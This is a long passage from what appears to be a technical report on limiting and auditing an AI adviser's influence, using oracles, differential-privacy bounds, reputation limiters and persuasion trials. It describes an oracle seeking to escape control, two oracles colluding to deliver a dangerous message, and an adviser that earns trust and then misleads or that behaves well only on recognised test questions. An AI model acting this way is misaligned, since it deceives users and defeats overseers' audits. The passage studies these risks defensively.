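Armstrong and O'Rourke, who designed the counterfactual oracle, also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which has to pick its answer from a fixed list. As a worst case, they assume that the AI is superintelligent and wants to escape human control, and that at least one possible message would lead its users to release it. The operator therefore lists only answers that seem unable to cause a release. In the most extreme version, the AI answers a single question with yes or no. For more general answers, the operator can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

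Restricting an AI to a list of answers protects users only if every answer on the list is harmless. But a short list limits the AI's influence even when some of its answers are harmful. If the AI chooses among n answers, it can make any event at most n times as likely as it would be if the answer were picked at random from the same list.

Suppose Maya asks whether to replace her boiler, and the list contains only yes and no. She takes out an expensive loan with probability 0.02 if she reads yes and 0.001 if she reads no. If a coin toss chose the answer, the probability would be 0.0105. The AI can raise this to 0.02, slightly less than double, by always answering yes.

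In general, let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the event's probability after each of the n answers. An answer drawn at random gives the event a probability of (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. The AI can raise the probability most by always giving the answer with the largest of these values. The largest can't exceed their sum, which is n times the probability under a random draw. The argument works separately for every situation Maya might be in, so it holds even if the AI knows far more about her than she does.

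When the AI must choose one of n possible answers, ln n takes the place of epsilon. The AI is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/n whose reference adviser picks an answer at random. One yes/no answer uses ln 2, about 0.69, of the budget, as much as 13 or 14 answers at the running example's limit of 0.0513. Ten yes/no answers can form 1,024 different sequences, and coin tosses produce any one of them with probability 1/1,024, whatever Maya asks in between. The AI can therefore make any sequence at most 1,024 times as likely as coin tosses would.

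| What the AI may answer | Possible records | Epsilon | Most a one-in-a-million event can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 0.69 | 2 in a million |
| One choice from 32 | 32 | 3.47 | 32 in a million |
| Ten yes/no answers | 1,024 | 6.93 | About 0.1% |
| One free sentence of 100 letters and spaces | About 10¹⁴³ | 330 | No limit |
| 1,000 yes/no answers | About 10³⁰¹ | 693 | No limit |

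For a one-in-a-million event, the bound stops ruling anything out at the twentieth yes/no answer. For common events, it rules nothing out from the first answer. If Maya would make the wrong choice half the time when a coin toss supplied the answer, one answer from the AI can make the wrong choice certain. Like the quantilizer's limit, the bound applies only to increases in an event's probability.

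The count of possible answers has to include everything the AI can vary. If it may decline to answer, a yes/no question has three answers and uses ln 3 of the budget. If it can choose when to reply, the timing also carries information. The bound doesn't limit the influence of whoever writes the list. If all ten boilers on a list come from one sponsor, the bound still holds, but even a random draw picks one of the sponsor's boilers.

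Armstrong and O'Rourke worry that answers which are safe alone could be dangerous together. Suppose the operator trusts any of the 32 possible 5-bit messages, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. The operator asks one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle can deliver half of a dangerous message, and both gain when the users read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break into parts someone can check one at a time. They also want the AI's reward to depend only on its next answer, so that it has no reason to plan a harmful series. The counting bound holds without either precaution, because it multiplies the numbers of possible messages from the two oracles (32 × 32 = 1,024) and so already allows for collusion.

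Unlike the counterfactual oracle, an oracle that must choose from a short list of answers can still gain by making its own answers come true. The list mostly stops the oracle from exploiting its choice of wording, a risk that *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns about. But if the oracle names the company whose shares will rise most next week, investors could bid those shares up because of the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle replies, and they advise users to prefer such questions.

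### The same argument in data analysis

Statisticians have also used this kind of counting to keep repeated checks on the same data reliable. A researcher often sets some data aside, called a holdout set, to check conclusions drawn from the rest. If she looks at the result of a check, adjusts her hypothesis and checks again, she gradually fits her hypothesis to accidents of the holdout set, and the checks become unreliable. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues limit this problem by counting how many different results she could have seen (*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, 2015).

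Suppose the first check can return one of 8 results. For any result fixed in advance, her next analysis would mislead her on at most one dataset in 1,000. The first result depends on the same data, so it may be one that leads to a misleading analysis. But she is misled only if the data are bad for at least one of the 8 results, and those chances add up to at most 8 in 1,000. In general, if β is the chance of failure for each fixed result, the chance with |Y| possible results is at most |Y| × β. Over several steps, |Y| is the product of the numbers of possible results at each step.

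For advice, the user's situation replaces the dataset and the AI's answer replaces the result. If each answer, fixed in advance, would do serious harm in at most one situation in a million, then an AI that studies the situation before picking one of n answers does serious harm in at most n situations in a million.

SparseValidate, an algorithm from the same work, gives long conversations a smaller epsilon because a record takes few bits to describe when most of the replies are the expected ones. For example, an AI might review a clinic's 1,000 treatment plans a year and be allowed only to approve or object. If it can object at most once a year, it can produce only 1,001 different records, slightly fewer than ten free yes/no answers allow. With up to ten objections, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ records and the epsilon is about 54, compared with 693 for 1,000 free yes/no answers. An epsilon of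 54 is still not a tight limit, but such a reviewer could be useful, since most plans presumably need no objection.

Dwork and colleagues note that limiting an output's length and making it differentially private are different protections. A yes/no answer can depend entirely on one input, so a sponsor could dictate it, which a small epsilon prevents. Differential privacy, however, doesn't limit how long an answer can be. They connect the two protections through max-information, the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can raise the probability of any particular dataset. Each protection limits max-information, and these limits add up from step to step, even when later steps depend on earlier outputs.

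An influence budget could mix them in a similar way. Suppose an adviser gives 900 answers with a limit of 0.0513 each and ten yes/no answers with no limit on the ratio. If the reference adviser tosses a coin on those ten questions, the basic total for increases is 46.2 + 6.9, or about 53.1.

### Influence that an adviser has to earn

Restricting answers limits good and bad advice alike. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami designed the influence limiter, which distinguishes between them, for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. Sellers have a reason to distort those predictions, and a market in paid votes developed around the article site Digg. Resnick and Sami presented the limiter in 2007 and summarised it a year later in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

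The limiter tracks how much each rater has helped or hurt the predictions for one user. When a rater changes the prediction for an item and the user later rates that item, the system can check whether the change reduced or increased the error. On the next item, the limiter caps the rater's influence so that the harm the rater could do is no more than their past net help plus a small starting allowance.

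A simple rule of this kind uses squared error. Suppose Maya asks how likely she is to enjoy each film she is considering, and without the AI's help she would see a prediction of 0.5. The AI starts with a balance of 0.05, and its weight w equals its balance, up to a maximum of 1. If the prediction without the AI is p and the AI's own prediction is q, Maya sees

(1 − w) × p + w × q.

After the film, the outcome o is 1 if she liked it and 0 if she didn't. The AI's balance then changes by

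w × [(o − p)² − (o − q)²].

Suppose the AI always predicts a 0.9 probability that Maya will like a film. When she likes it, the bracket is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, so the balance grows by 24%. When she doesn't, the bracket is 0.25 − 0.81 = −0.56, so the balance shrinks by 56%.

| Film | AI's weight | Prediction Maya sees | Does she like it? | Change in squared error | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
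| 1 | 0.050 | 0.520 | Yes | −0.020 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.525 | Yes | −0.024 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.531 | No | +0.032 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.034 | 0.514 | Yes | −0.013 | 0.042 |

The total damage can't exceed the starting allowance, for two reasons. First, the balance never goes below zero. The bracket is never below −1, so the AI can lose at most its weight on one film, and its weight is never more than its balance. Second, the squared error of a blend of two predictions is never more than the same blend of their squared errors, so the AI's balance grows by no more than the real improvement it causes and falls by at least the real damage. On the first film the balance rose by 0.012 for an improvement of 0.020, and on the third it fell by 0.043 for damage of 0.032. Over all the films, the net damage can't exceed the fall in the balance, which is at most the 0.05 it started with.

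This argument doesn't depend on the number of films, so even over a million films, an AI that was certain and wrong every time would add only about 0.034 to Maya's total squared error. A composition theorem can't give a limit like this, because it counts every departure from the reference adviser, including the good ones, and can't offset the total for them.

Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with up to n fake identities can't cause total damage greater than c. Giving each identity a starting allowance of c/n makes a system robust in this sense, and the proof doesn't depend on what share of the raters are honest. They contrast their method, the influence limiter, with a proposal for voting systems that fixes how far any participant can move a result. The influence limiter caps net damage instead, so informative raters can gain more influence over time. A rater that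 wants as much future influence as possible also does best by rating honestly.

### The cost of resisting fake raters

At first, the limiter ignores much of what a good rater knows. With the numbers above, an AI that predicts 0.9 and is right every time needs 14 films to reach full weight. If it is right 90% of the time, as its predictions imply, it needs about 27. Halving the starting allowance adds only about three films to the 14, because the balance grows by a constant factor with each success. Resnick and Sami proved that the information the limiter discards from each genuine rater is at most proportional to log(n/c).

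In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), they proved that no design can reduce the loss by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Any system that resists n false raters has to discard about log n units of information from each genuine one. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Until a system has seen many ratings, it can't reliably distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser, so if it limits the guessers it must often limit the informed rater too.

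A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. If 1,000 fake raters guess yes or no at random, about one will be right ten times in a row. With a million, about one will be right twenty times in a row. A genuine expert therefore needs more than ten correct answers in a row to stand out from the first group and more than twenty to stand out from the second. Because the required streak keeps growing with the number of fakes, no useful system can resist an unlimited number of them.

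Both results assume that the same rater advises the same user repeatedly. Maya buys a boiler perhaps once in fifteen years, so she could never build up a boiler adviser's record on her own. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, showed how strangers could pool their experience. In each round, two participants have a chance to deal with each other. One of them may be a fixed resource, such as a film or a shop. An algorithm keeps a probability for every pair, starting at 1, and adjusts it in small steps as people report how their dealings went.

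Over k rounds per participant, each malicious participant lowers the honest users' total payoff by at most a constant multiple of k^(2/3), compared with what they would have earned by dealing only with one another. Leaving out the constant, that is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million, so the maximum loss per round shrinks. Christiano also proved that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant multiple of √k, or about 32 after 1,000 rounds without the constant. The version that Christiano (2016) presented at the Conference on Learning Theory works even when most participants are malicious.

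Christiano compares this trade-off with the work of Resnick and Sami. His protocol needs no repeated advice from the same source, but the damage per fake identity keeps growing instead of stopping at a constant. The protocol also only filters proposals, so it can help a user decide whether to accept an offer but not which of a hundred offers is best. The user has to judge what she would lose by accepting a mediocre one.

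Christiano's main example involves favours that are sometimes worthless by chance. Someone who gets no benefit can't tell a favour that failed from one that never took place. Maya would have the same difficulty if a recommended boiler broke down, since one breakdown could be bad luck or slanted advice. Only pooling many households' experience can separate the two, and that requires honest reports. Christiano notes that one limitation of the protocol is that honest users have no incentive to follow it.

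### When the rater is an AI adviser

Both reputation methods score an adviser by outcomes, but an adviser with an agenda doesn't always cause bad outcomes. In the running example, the two products suit the user equally well, so the tilted adviser's 25 extra recommendations a year cause no error, and the influence limiter would deduct nothing from its balance. Once the adviser had full weight, it could name the sponsor's product every time. The limiter caps harm rather than influence, but it does avoid the main fault of comparing advice with no advice, because good answers add to the balance instead of using up a budget.

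A limit based on past accuracy also needs outcomes that someone can observe. Maya finds out whether she liked a film the same evening. If she replaces her boiler on the AI's advice, nobody learns how long a repair would have lasted. For an oracle that picks research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the partial remedy of also funding a random project from the list and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two results. An institution that makes hundreds of similar decisions could do this, but a person making one can't. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) used synthetic data to simulate a system where reviewers stake their reputation on assessments. The system rarely settled criticisms because the evidence it needed was seldom available. Nobody has built the system, but advice about careers or investments would probably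 face the same lack of evidence.

If the score comes from the user's opinion, the adviser can influence it. A viewer who reads that she will love a film may rate it more highly, and the AI then gains weight from a rating it helped to create. Scores based on facts, such as a repair bill, are safer.

Delayed outcomes can break the guarantee, because the proof assumes that the balance is up to date before the next answer. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 answers before any outcome arrives, each with a weight of 0.05, and is certain and wrong every time. Each answer adds about 0.026 to the squared error, so the total increase is about 26, when the guarantee would keep it below 0.05. To keep the guarantee, the operator would have to set aside part of the balance for each unsettled answer. A balance of 0.05 shared among 1,000 answers is 0.00005 each, so the AI would have practically no influence for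 the whole year.

Even when outcomes are known promptly, an adviser can earn trust on easy questions and then mislead on an important one. After 14 correct film predictions, the AI in the example has full weight, so if Maya then asks whether a repaired boiler is likely to last the winter, she sees the AI's prediction alone. If the boiler would last but the AI puts the probability at zero, its balance falls by 0.75. Its total record is still better than having no AI, so the guarantee holds, because it counts an error about a boiler the same as an error about a film. Prost traces the general problem to the economics of repeated games, where a player can benefit from building a reputation for being a type of person they are not, and notes that a system called TrustGuard tries to detect participants who alternate between good and bad behaviour.

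The operator can partly fix this by measuring errors in money, multiplying each squared error by the amount at stake. The AI's weight is then its balance divided by that amount, again with a maximum of 1. The proof still works, because the AI can't lose more than its balance on one question. If each film has £10 at stake and the AI starts with £0.50, the 14 correct predictions raise its balance to about £10.16. With £2,000 at stake on the boiler, its weight is about 0.005, and it can move a prediction of 0.5 by at most about 0.0025. Maya is well protected, but the AI has almost no influence on the decision where she most needs help. Someone other than the AI would also have to put a value on the stakes before the AI answers.

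Separate balances for separate subjects would stop an AI from using its record on film recommendations to push a particular boiler, but each new subject would bring a new starting allowance, as does each new identity. An operator that replaced its assistant with a renamed version every week and started each one at 0.05 could cause damage of up to 2.6 in a year. A new version should inherit its predecessor's balance, or start from zero until it has earned some weight on test questions with known answers.

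Resnick and Sami also point out that their measure is limited because it scores only the immediate change in a prediction. It does not cover an attacker who accepts a small loss now to distort later predictions, a case they leave for future work. An AI adviser has more ways to do this than a film rater, because one answer can change what the user asks next, whom else she consults and how she judges the outcome.

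## Measuring how much an answer changes decisions

An operator that has set a per-answer limit still needs to check that the adviser stays within it, and a regulator may have to judge an adviser whose operator set no limit. An auditor can compare the answers the AI gives with and without the suspected agenda. Researchers can also measure the effect on people by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which adviser, and comparing what the groups go on to do.

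### Comparing the answers

For a measurement at the source, the auditor fixes the question and the conversation before it, then asks the question many times with the agenda and many times without. The tilted adviser in the running example should name the sponsor's product in about 52.5% of the first set and 50% of the second. Chance variation easily hides a gap that small. With 100 answers in a set, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. (An operator that can read the model's probabilities directly has no need to sample, though it learns only about the conversations it checks.)

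*Just Ask for a Table* used 100 trials per model, enough to find rates of sponsored recommendations from 17% to 81%. It also shows how easily such measurements go wrong. A second AI model labelled the answers, and an early version of the setup limited its output to 64 tokens. One labelling model that reasoned before answering used all 64 without giving a label. The software recorded those trials as unclear, so the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%. Two other faults also shifted rates by tens of percentage points. Measured rates also go out of date. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, against about 71% in the original study, probably because its developer had changed the model in between.

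To count answers, an auditor has to sort them into categories, such as "names the sponsor's product". Sorting is post-processing, so it can hide a difference between two advisers but can't create one. The epsilon calculated from the categories is therefore a lower bound on the epsilon for the full text. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often attached warnings to the unsponsored books. The neutral chatbot described both in nearly the same way. Counting which books each chatbot listed could have missed most of this, even though the warnings were the strongest predictor of a sponsored choice.

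An adviser with an agenda can also influence decisions through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping agent that questions the shopper before a language model makes the final choice. In 40 test cases, the model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after one targeted to help the sponsor. A judge reviewed 20 of the targeted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's visible answers, so an auditor checking only for that consistency would have found nothing wrong. The per-answer limit on influence therefore needs to cover the adviser's questions too.

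### Comparing what people do

Because of post-processing, a proven limit on answers also limits decisions, for any user and at any later date.

A small measured effect doesn't imply a small epsilon. Suppose a slanted answer raises Maya's chance of replacing her boiler from 0.5 to 0.9, but lowers her neighbour's from 0.5 to 0.1 because he distrusts sales talk. In a trial with equal numbers of people like each of them, half would replace their boilers with or without the slanted answer. The measured effect would be zero, although the epsilon for each person is 1.61. The effect would also be zero if everyone ignored the adviser, however slanted its answers.

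A trial can detect changes only in the outcomes it measures. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, and the share who kept the book didn't differ significantly between groups. If that had been the only outcome measured, the trial would have missed a 34-point change in which books people chose.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI's effect on opinions predicts its effect on behaviour. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with AI models, most of which were trying to get them to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, persuasion raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most were not those that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across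 15 combinations of model and prompt and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, and neither was significant. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. With so few conditions, the correlations are imprecise, but they don't support using a small change in opinion as evidence of a small change in behaviour.

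Counting manipulative phrases isn't a reliable way to measure an AI's influence either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either discussed policy, finance or health with an AI or read information cards. How often the AI used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Results also differed by topic and country, so findings from one setting may not apply in another.

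### Turning a trial into an epsilon

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) sets out a conversion for privacy tests that works equally well for trials. Let a be the share of people who make some decision when the adviser has the agenda, and b the share when it doesn't. An (ε, δ) limit requires a ≤ e^ε × b + δ, so

ε ≥ ln((a − δ)/b).

The same reasoning applied to the people who don't make the decision gives

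ε ≥ ln((1 − b − δ)/(1 − a)).

The estimate is the larger value. To allow for chance, the auditor replaces a with the lower end of its confidence interval and b with the upper end. The auditor must also choose the decision before seeing the data, because among many possible decisions a few will differ by chance.

Salvi and colleagues provide the best example, because their two chatbots had the same interface and differed only in the instruction to persuade. Each had about 400 users. A sponsored book was chosen by 61.2% of those using the persuasive chatbot and 26.8% of those using the other, which gives the epsilon of 0.83 calculated earlier. The 95% confidence intervals are 56.4% to 65.9% and 22.5% to 31.2%, so a cautious estimate of epsilon is ln(0.564/0.312), or about 0.59. Allowing a delta of one in a million doesn't noticeably change the result. One conversation with the persuasive chatbot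 therefore used at least as much budget as eleven of the tilted adviser's answers.

The same method gives no positive lower bound on epsilon for the 40 simulated shopping cases, despite the 30-point gap, because the two intervals overlap. The interval for 28 sponsored choices out of 40 starts at about 53%, and the interval for 16 out of 40 ends at about 57%. A paired comparison detects an effect. The targeted question switched 12 cases to the sponsored choice and none away from it, and if the question made no difference, all 12 changes would go the same way about once in 2,000 tries. A positive bound on epsilon would still require more cases.

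*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters, four of them world champions, and the best could earn a £1,000 prize. In the first two experiments, the AI raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points over the control group. The most persuasive human group, debaters who had been able to practise against the AI, raised it by 9.7.

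Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Those shares give an epsilon between 0.35 and 0.69. But the AI and the humans argued for the same proposal, so this epsilon measures how much more persuasive the AI was than a human and leaves out any effect they had in common.

The fourth experiment measured money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average share donated by 21.3 points over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6. A gap in points doesn't fix a ratio, because 21 points is a much larger factor on top of 5% than on top of 40%. It does set a minimum. If the lower average is small, the ratio between the amounts donated is large, and if the higher average is close to 100%, the ratio between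 the amounts kept is large. The larger of the two ratios is smallest when the averages sit equally far on either side of 50%. For a gap of d, that gives

ε ≥ ln((1 + d)/(1 − d)),

which is 0.43 for a gap of 0.213. This works for averages as well as for yes-or-no decisions, provided the quantity has a fixed minimum and maximum.

| Trial | Compared with | Measured difference | Epsilon is at least |
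|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, choice of book | Same chatbot, not persuading | 61.2% against 26.8% | 0.83 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Chat on an unrelated topic | 21.3 points | 0.43 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Chat on an unrelated topic | 19.7 points | 0.40 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy opinions | Chat on an unrelated topic | 13.9 points | 0.28 |

These figures use the central estimates, and more cautious estimates give lower values. For donations, the bottom of the confidence interval is 16.6 points, which gives an epsilon of 0.34. Only the book trial isolates the effect of an agenda. The other three compare advice with no advice, so honest facts about a charity count toward epsilon as much as pressure does.

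The measured effect also depends on when researchers measure it. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so the minimum epsilon fell from 0.26 to 0.04. There was no detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The researchers leave open whether the effect would persist or grow with repeated conversations, the case that matters most for a daily adviser.

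In one experiment the researchers also slowed the AI down and had it write about 55 words per message instead of nearly 300. This eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters and left an effect of about 9.7 points. Even these short, slow answers had an epsilon of at least 0.19, nearly four times the per-answer limit in the running example.

### How many people a trial needs

The effects in these trials are large because the AI was trying to persuade. An influence budget has to deal with much smaller ones. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

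n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The gap between the groups is squared, so detecting a gap half as large requires recruiting four times as many people.

| Decision without the agenda | With the agenda | Epsilon | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.22 | About 385 |
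| 50% | 52.5% | 0.051 | About 6,300 |
| 50% | 51.25% | 0.025 | About 25,000 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 0.010 | About 157,000 |

Salvi and colleagues aimed for 400 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points. When they labelled the sponsored books and warned participants, the share who chose one fell by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so we can't tell from this trial whether the label works.

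The second row of the table shows the tilted adviser's effect if users always buy what it names. If they follow it half the time and otherwise choose at random, the effect halves and the third row applies. At the $2 that Salvi and colleagues paid each participant before bonuses, testing a single question would cost about $25,000 for the second row and about $630,000 for the last. Changes in rare outcomes are even harder to detect. If a serious mistake happens once in 1,000 cases, an epsilon of 0.0513 could raise the rate to 1.05 in 1,000, and detecting that increase would take about 5.8 million people per group.

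A longer trial needs fewer people, because each person makes more choices. If the number of times users would buy the sponsor's product anyway varies with a standard deviation of 100 purchases in 1,000, then following about 260 people per group for a year would be enough to detect the tilted adviser's 25 extra sales. But the result would arrive only after a year of tilted advice, and the average could hide a much stronger tilt in the advice some users get.

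Simulated users would make large samples easy to collect. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), steering by an outside provider raised the share of simulated users who authorised that provider's option by up to 77.4 percentage points. Results like that can show which kinds of steering are worth a trial with real users, but a two-point effect could easily come from the simulation.

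So an operator can't set a per-answer limit of 0.01 or 0.05 by running trials and keeping the answers that pass. It has to build the limit into how the adviser produces answers, for instance by returning the reference adviser's own answer most of the time. Trials can still reveal an adviser that exceeds its limit by a wide margin.

### Auditing a claimed limit

Privacy researchers test such claims with a guessing game. In the version that *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) describes, a coin toss selects one of two neighbouring inputs, the program runs on it, and a decoder guesses from the output which input it was. After many rounds, the decoder's error rates give a lower bound on epsilon by the same conversion as for trials. If this bound exceeds the epsilon the program's makers claim, the claim is probably false. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that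 auditors may craft the pair of inputs, which lets them look for the worst case.

For an AI adviser, the coin toss would decide whether the agenda is switched on. Suppose the operator claims an epsilon of 0.0513 per answer, but the adviser names the sponsor's product 55% of the time with the agenda on and 50% with it off, which is an epsilon of about 0.105. With 1,000 answers per condition, the confidence intervals overlap and the lower bound on epsilon is zero. With 10,000 per condition, the auditor can expect a lower bound of about 0.064, which is enough to reject the claim.

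Auditing a whole year's total this way is impractical, because the number of observations limits how large an epsilon an auditor can demonstrate. *UniAud* (2025) points out that this limit applies even when every guess is correct. With 1,000 guesses under each condition, all correct, the largest demonstrable epsilon at 95% confidence is about 5.6, and with 10,000 it is about 7.9. Reaching the tilted adviser's advanced total of 9.8 would take about 67,000 correct guesses under each condition, with no errors, and each guess would require a full year of answers.

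Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) explain in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* that outside testing can refute a claim of differential privacy but can't generally establish one, because the limit must hold for every pair of neighbouring inputs and every possible output. The adviser that slants its advice only when a user mentions being in a hurry would pass any audit in which no test user mentioned it. An adviser that can recognise test questions could behave well only on those.

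Kifer and colleagues want confidence to rest mainly on a mathematical proof, with code review and tests to check that the software matches the proof. Such a proof is possible for an adviser that returns the reference adviser's answer 95% of the time. An audit would then look for a fault that the proof rules out by assumption, such as a random-number generator that repeats its output.

### Agendas learned in training

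All of this assumes that someone can switch the agenda off. For a preference learned in training, that means retraining the model without the data responsible. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison between the original and retrained models into a privacy audit. Its measure, f-influence, is how easily a test could use the model's performance on a chosen question to tell whether a given set of examples was in the training data.

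In principle, developers would train the model many times, leaving the examples out at random in half the runs, and record a statistic such as the model's error on the test question. They need many runs because training is itself random. Panda and colleagues illustrate this with two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point only one time in ten. The average effect is the same, but a single retraining would nearly always show the first effect and usually not the second.

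To keep that information, f-influence records the test's lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate. Panda and colleagues prove that over the many small updates of training, this curve approaches the one for distinguishing two bell curves a distance μ apart. The single number μ then describes the whole curve. For example, if the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 36% miss rate, μ is about 2. Unlike epsilon, μ has a sign, which shows the direction of the influence.

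If the separation at each update is at most μ, then by composition it is at most μ√k over k updates, just as the tilted adviser's separation of 0.05 for one answer became 1.58 over 1,000. Panda and colleagues can therefore estimate the influence on single updates during one training run and work out the total, which keeps the computation manageable. At each update they compare two batches of training data, one with the suspect examples and one without, by how closely the change each batch would make to the model matches the change that training on the test question would make. They planted examples meant to steer the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and report that the method reliably found them.

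A developer could use a sponsor's promotional pages as the suspect set and questions about boilers as the test. But planted examples are probably easier to find than ordinary marketing, and the method needs access to the model throughout training, which outside auditors rarely have. The measured μ is also an estimate for one dataset, while differential privacy's limit covers the worst case over all neighbouring datasets, so μ can't replace a proven epsilon in a ledger. And μ applies only to the chosen test questions, so a small value for boilers wouldn't rule out a large one for heating insurance.

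## Keeping a running total and acting when it runs out

All the totals so far are for a year planned before the first question, with 1,000 answers and a limit of 0.0513 on each. A real operator doesn't know at the start of the year how many questions Maya will ask. It may also want to set a higher limit for some questions than for others, since the AI's judgement is worth more on a boiler than on a kettle. It has to make those choices during the year, and they will depend on what Maya and the AI have already said.

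Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, pointed out that the usual composition theorems let each question depend on earlier answers but require the number of answers, and the limit on each one's privacy loss, to be fixed in advance. Their example is a program that keeps querying a database until a noisy answer rises above a threshold. Because the program could run for any length of time, the theorems give no useful limit on its total privacy loss beforehand.

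The usual formula for basic composition still holds if the answers are counted only after the conversation ends, because the limits add up whatever happens. The formula for advanced composition fails, because whoever decides when to stop can wait until the privacy loss happens to be high. Suppose that person checks the loss after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 answers. Most of the answers behind each check came after the previous check, so the four checks are nearly independent, and together they give roughly four times the chance of finding an excessive loss that one check would. Medical researchers make the same mistake when they test their data after every patient and stop when the result looks significant.

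### Filters and odometers

Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this setting. A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget, checks the privacy loss each proposed step could add before it runs, and returns either "continue" or "halt". A privacy odometer has no budget, but after every step it gives an upper limit on the total loss so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these limits hold at once. An operator that wants to cap an adviser's influence needs a filter, while an odometer suits an auditor watching an adviser that has no cap.

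The filter for basic composition adds up the limits and halts when the next one would take the sum over the budget. *DDUO*, a 2021 paper on tracking privacy loss as a program runs, notes that this needs no more budget than a schedule fixed in advance, but that the 2016 filter for advanced composition has slightly worse constants. In the running example, with δ at one in a million, the 2016 filter needs a budget of about 14.5 to allow the year's 1,000 answers, compared with 9.8 for a fixed schedule.

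*Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) later removed that penalty by proving that Rényi divergence limits add up even when each limit depends on earlier answers. The proof tracks the ratio between the two advisers' probabilities of the conversation so far, raised to the power α and divided by e^((α−1)R), where R is the sum of the divergence limits so far. This quantity starts at 1, and because each answer stays within its own limit, its average never rises, whatever came before. The average is therefore at most 1 whenever the conversation stops, just as a gambler in a game that never favours him can't come out ahead on average by choosing when to leave. If the filter keeps R within a budget B, the conversation's total divergence is at most B.

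Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, did the same for ordinary epsilon limits, and also covered answers with a delta of their own. For answers without one, the conversation has to stop before

½V + √(2V ln(1/δ)) > ε(total),

where V is the sum of the squared limits, including the limit on the answer about to come. For 1,000 answers at 0.0513, V is 2.63 and the left side is 9.8, exactly Steinke's figure for a fixed schedule. What matters is V and not the number of answers, so 250 answers with twice the limit use the same amount.

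A filter gives one guarantee, which covers the whole conversation under one budget. An odometer's bound has to hold at every length of conversation, and Rogers and colleagues proved that it must sometimes be looser as a result. The difference is small and practically disappears when δ is tiny. Whitehouse and colleagues give three odometers, whose bounds for the running example are as follows.

| Answers at 0.0513 | Length fixed in advance | Filter odometer | Mixture odometer | Stitched odometer |
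|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 40.1 | 60.0 | 42.8 | 44.4 |

The filter odometer matches the fixed-length total at one chosen point, here 1,000 answers, and gets steadily worse the further the count is from that point. The mixture odometer, tuned to the same point, is never far from the fixed-length total. The stitched odometer grows most slowly in the very long run but gives no reading until V passes a starting value, here its value after 100 answers.

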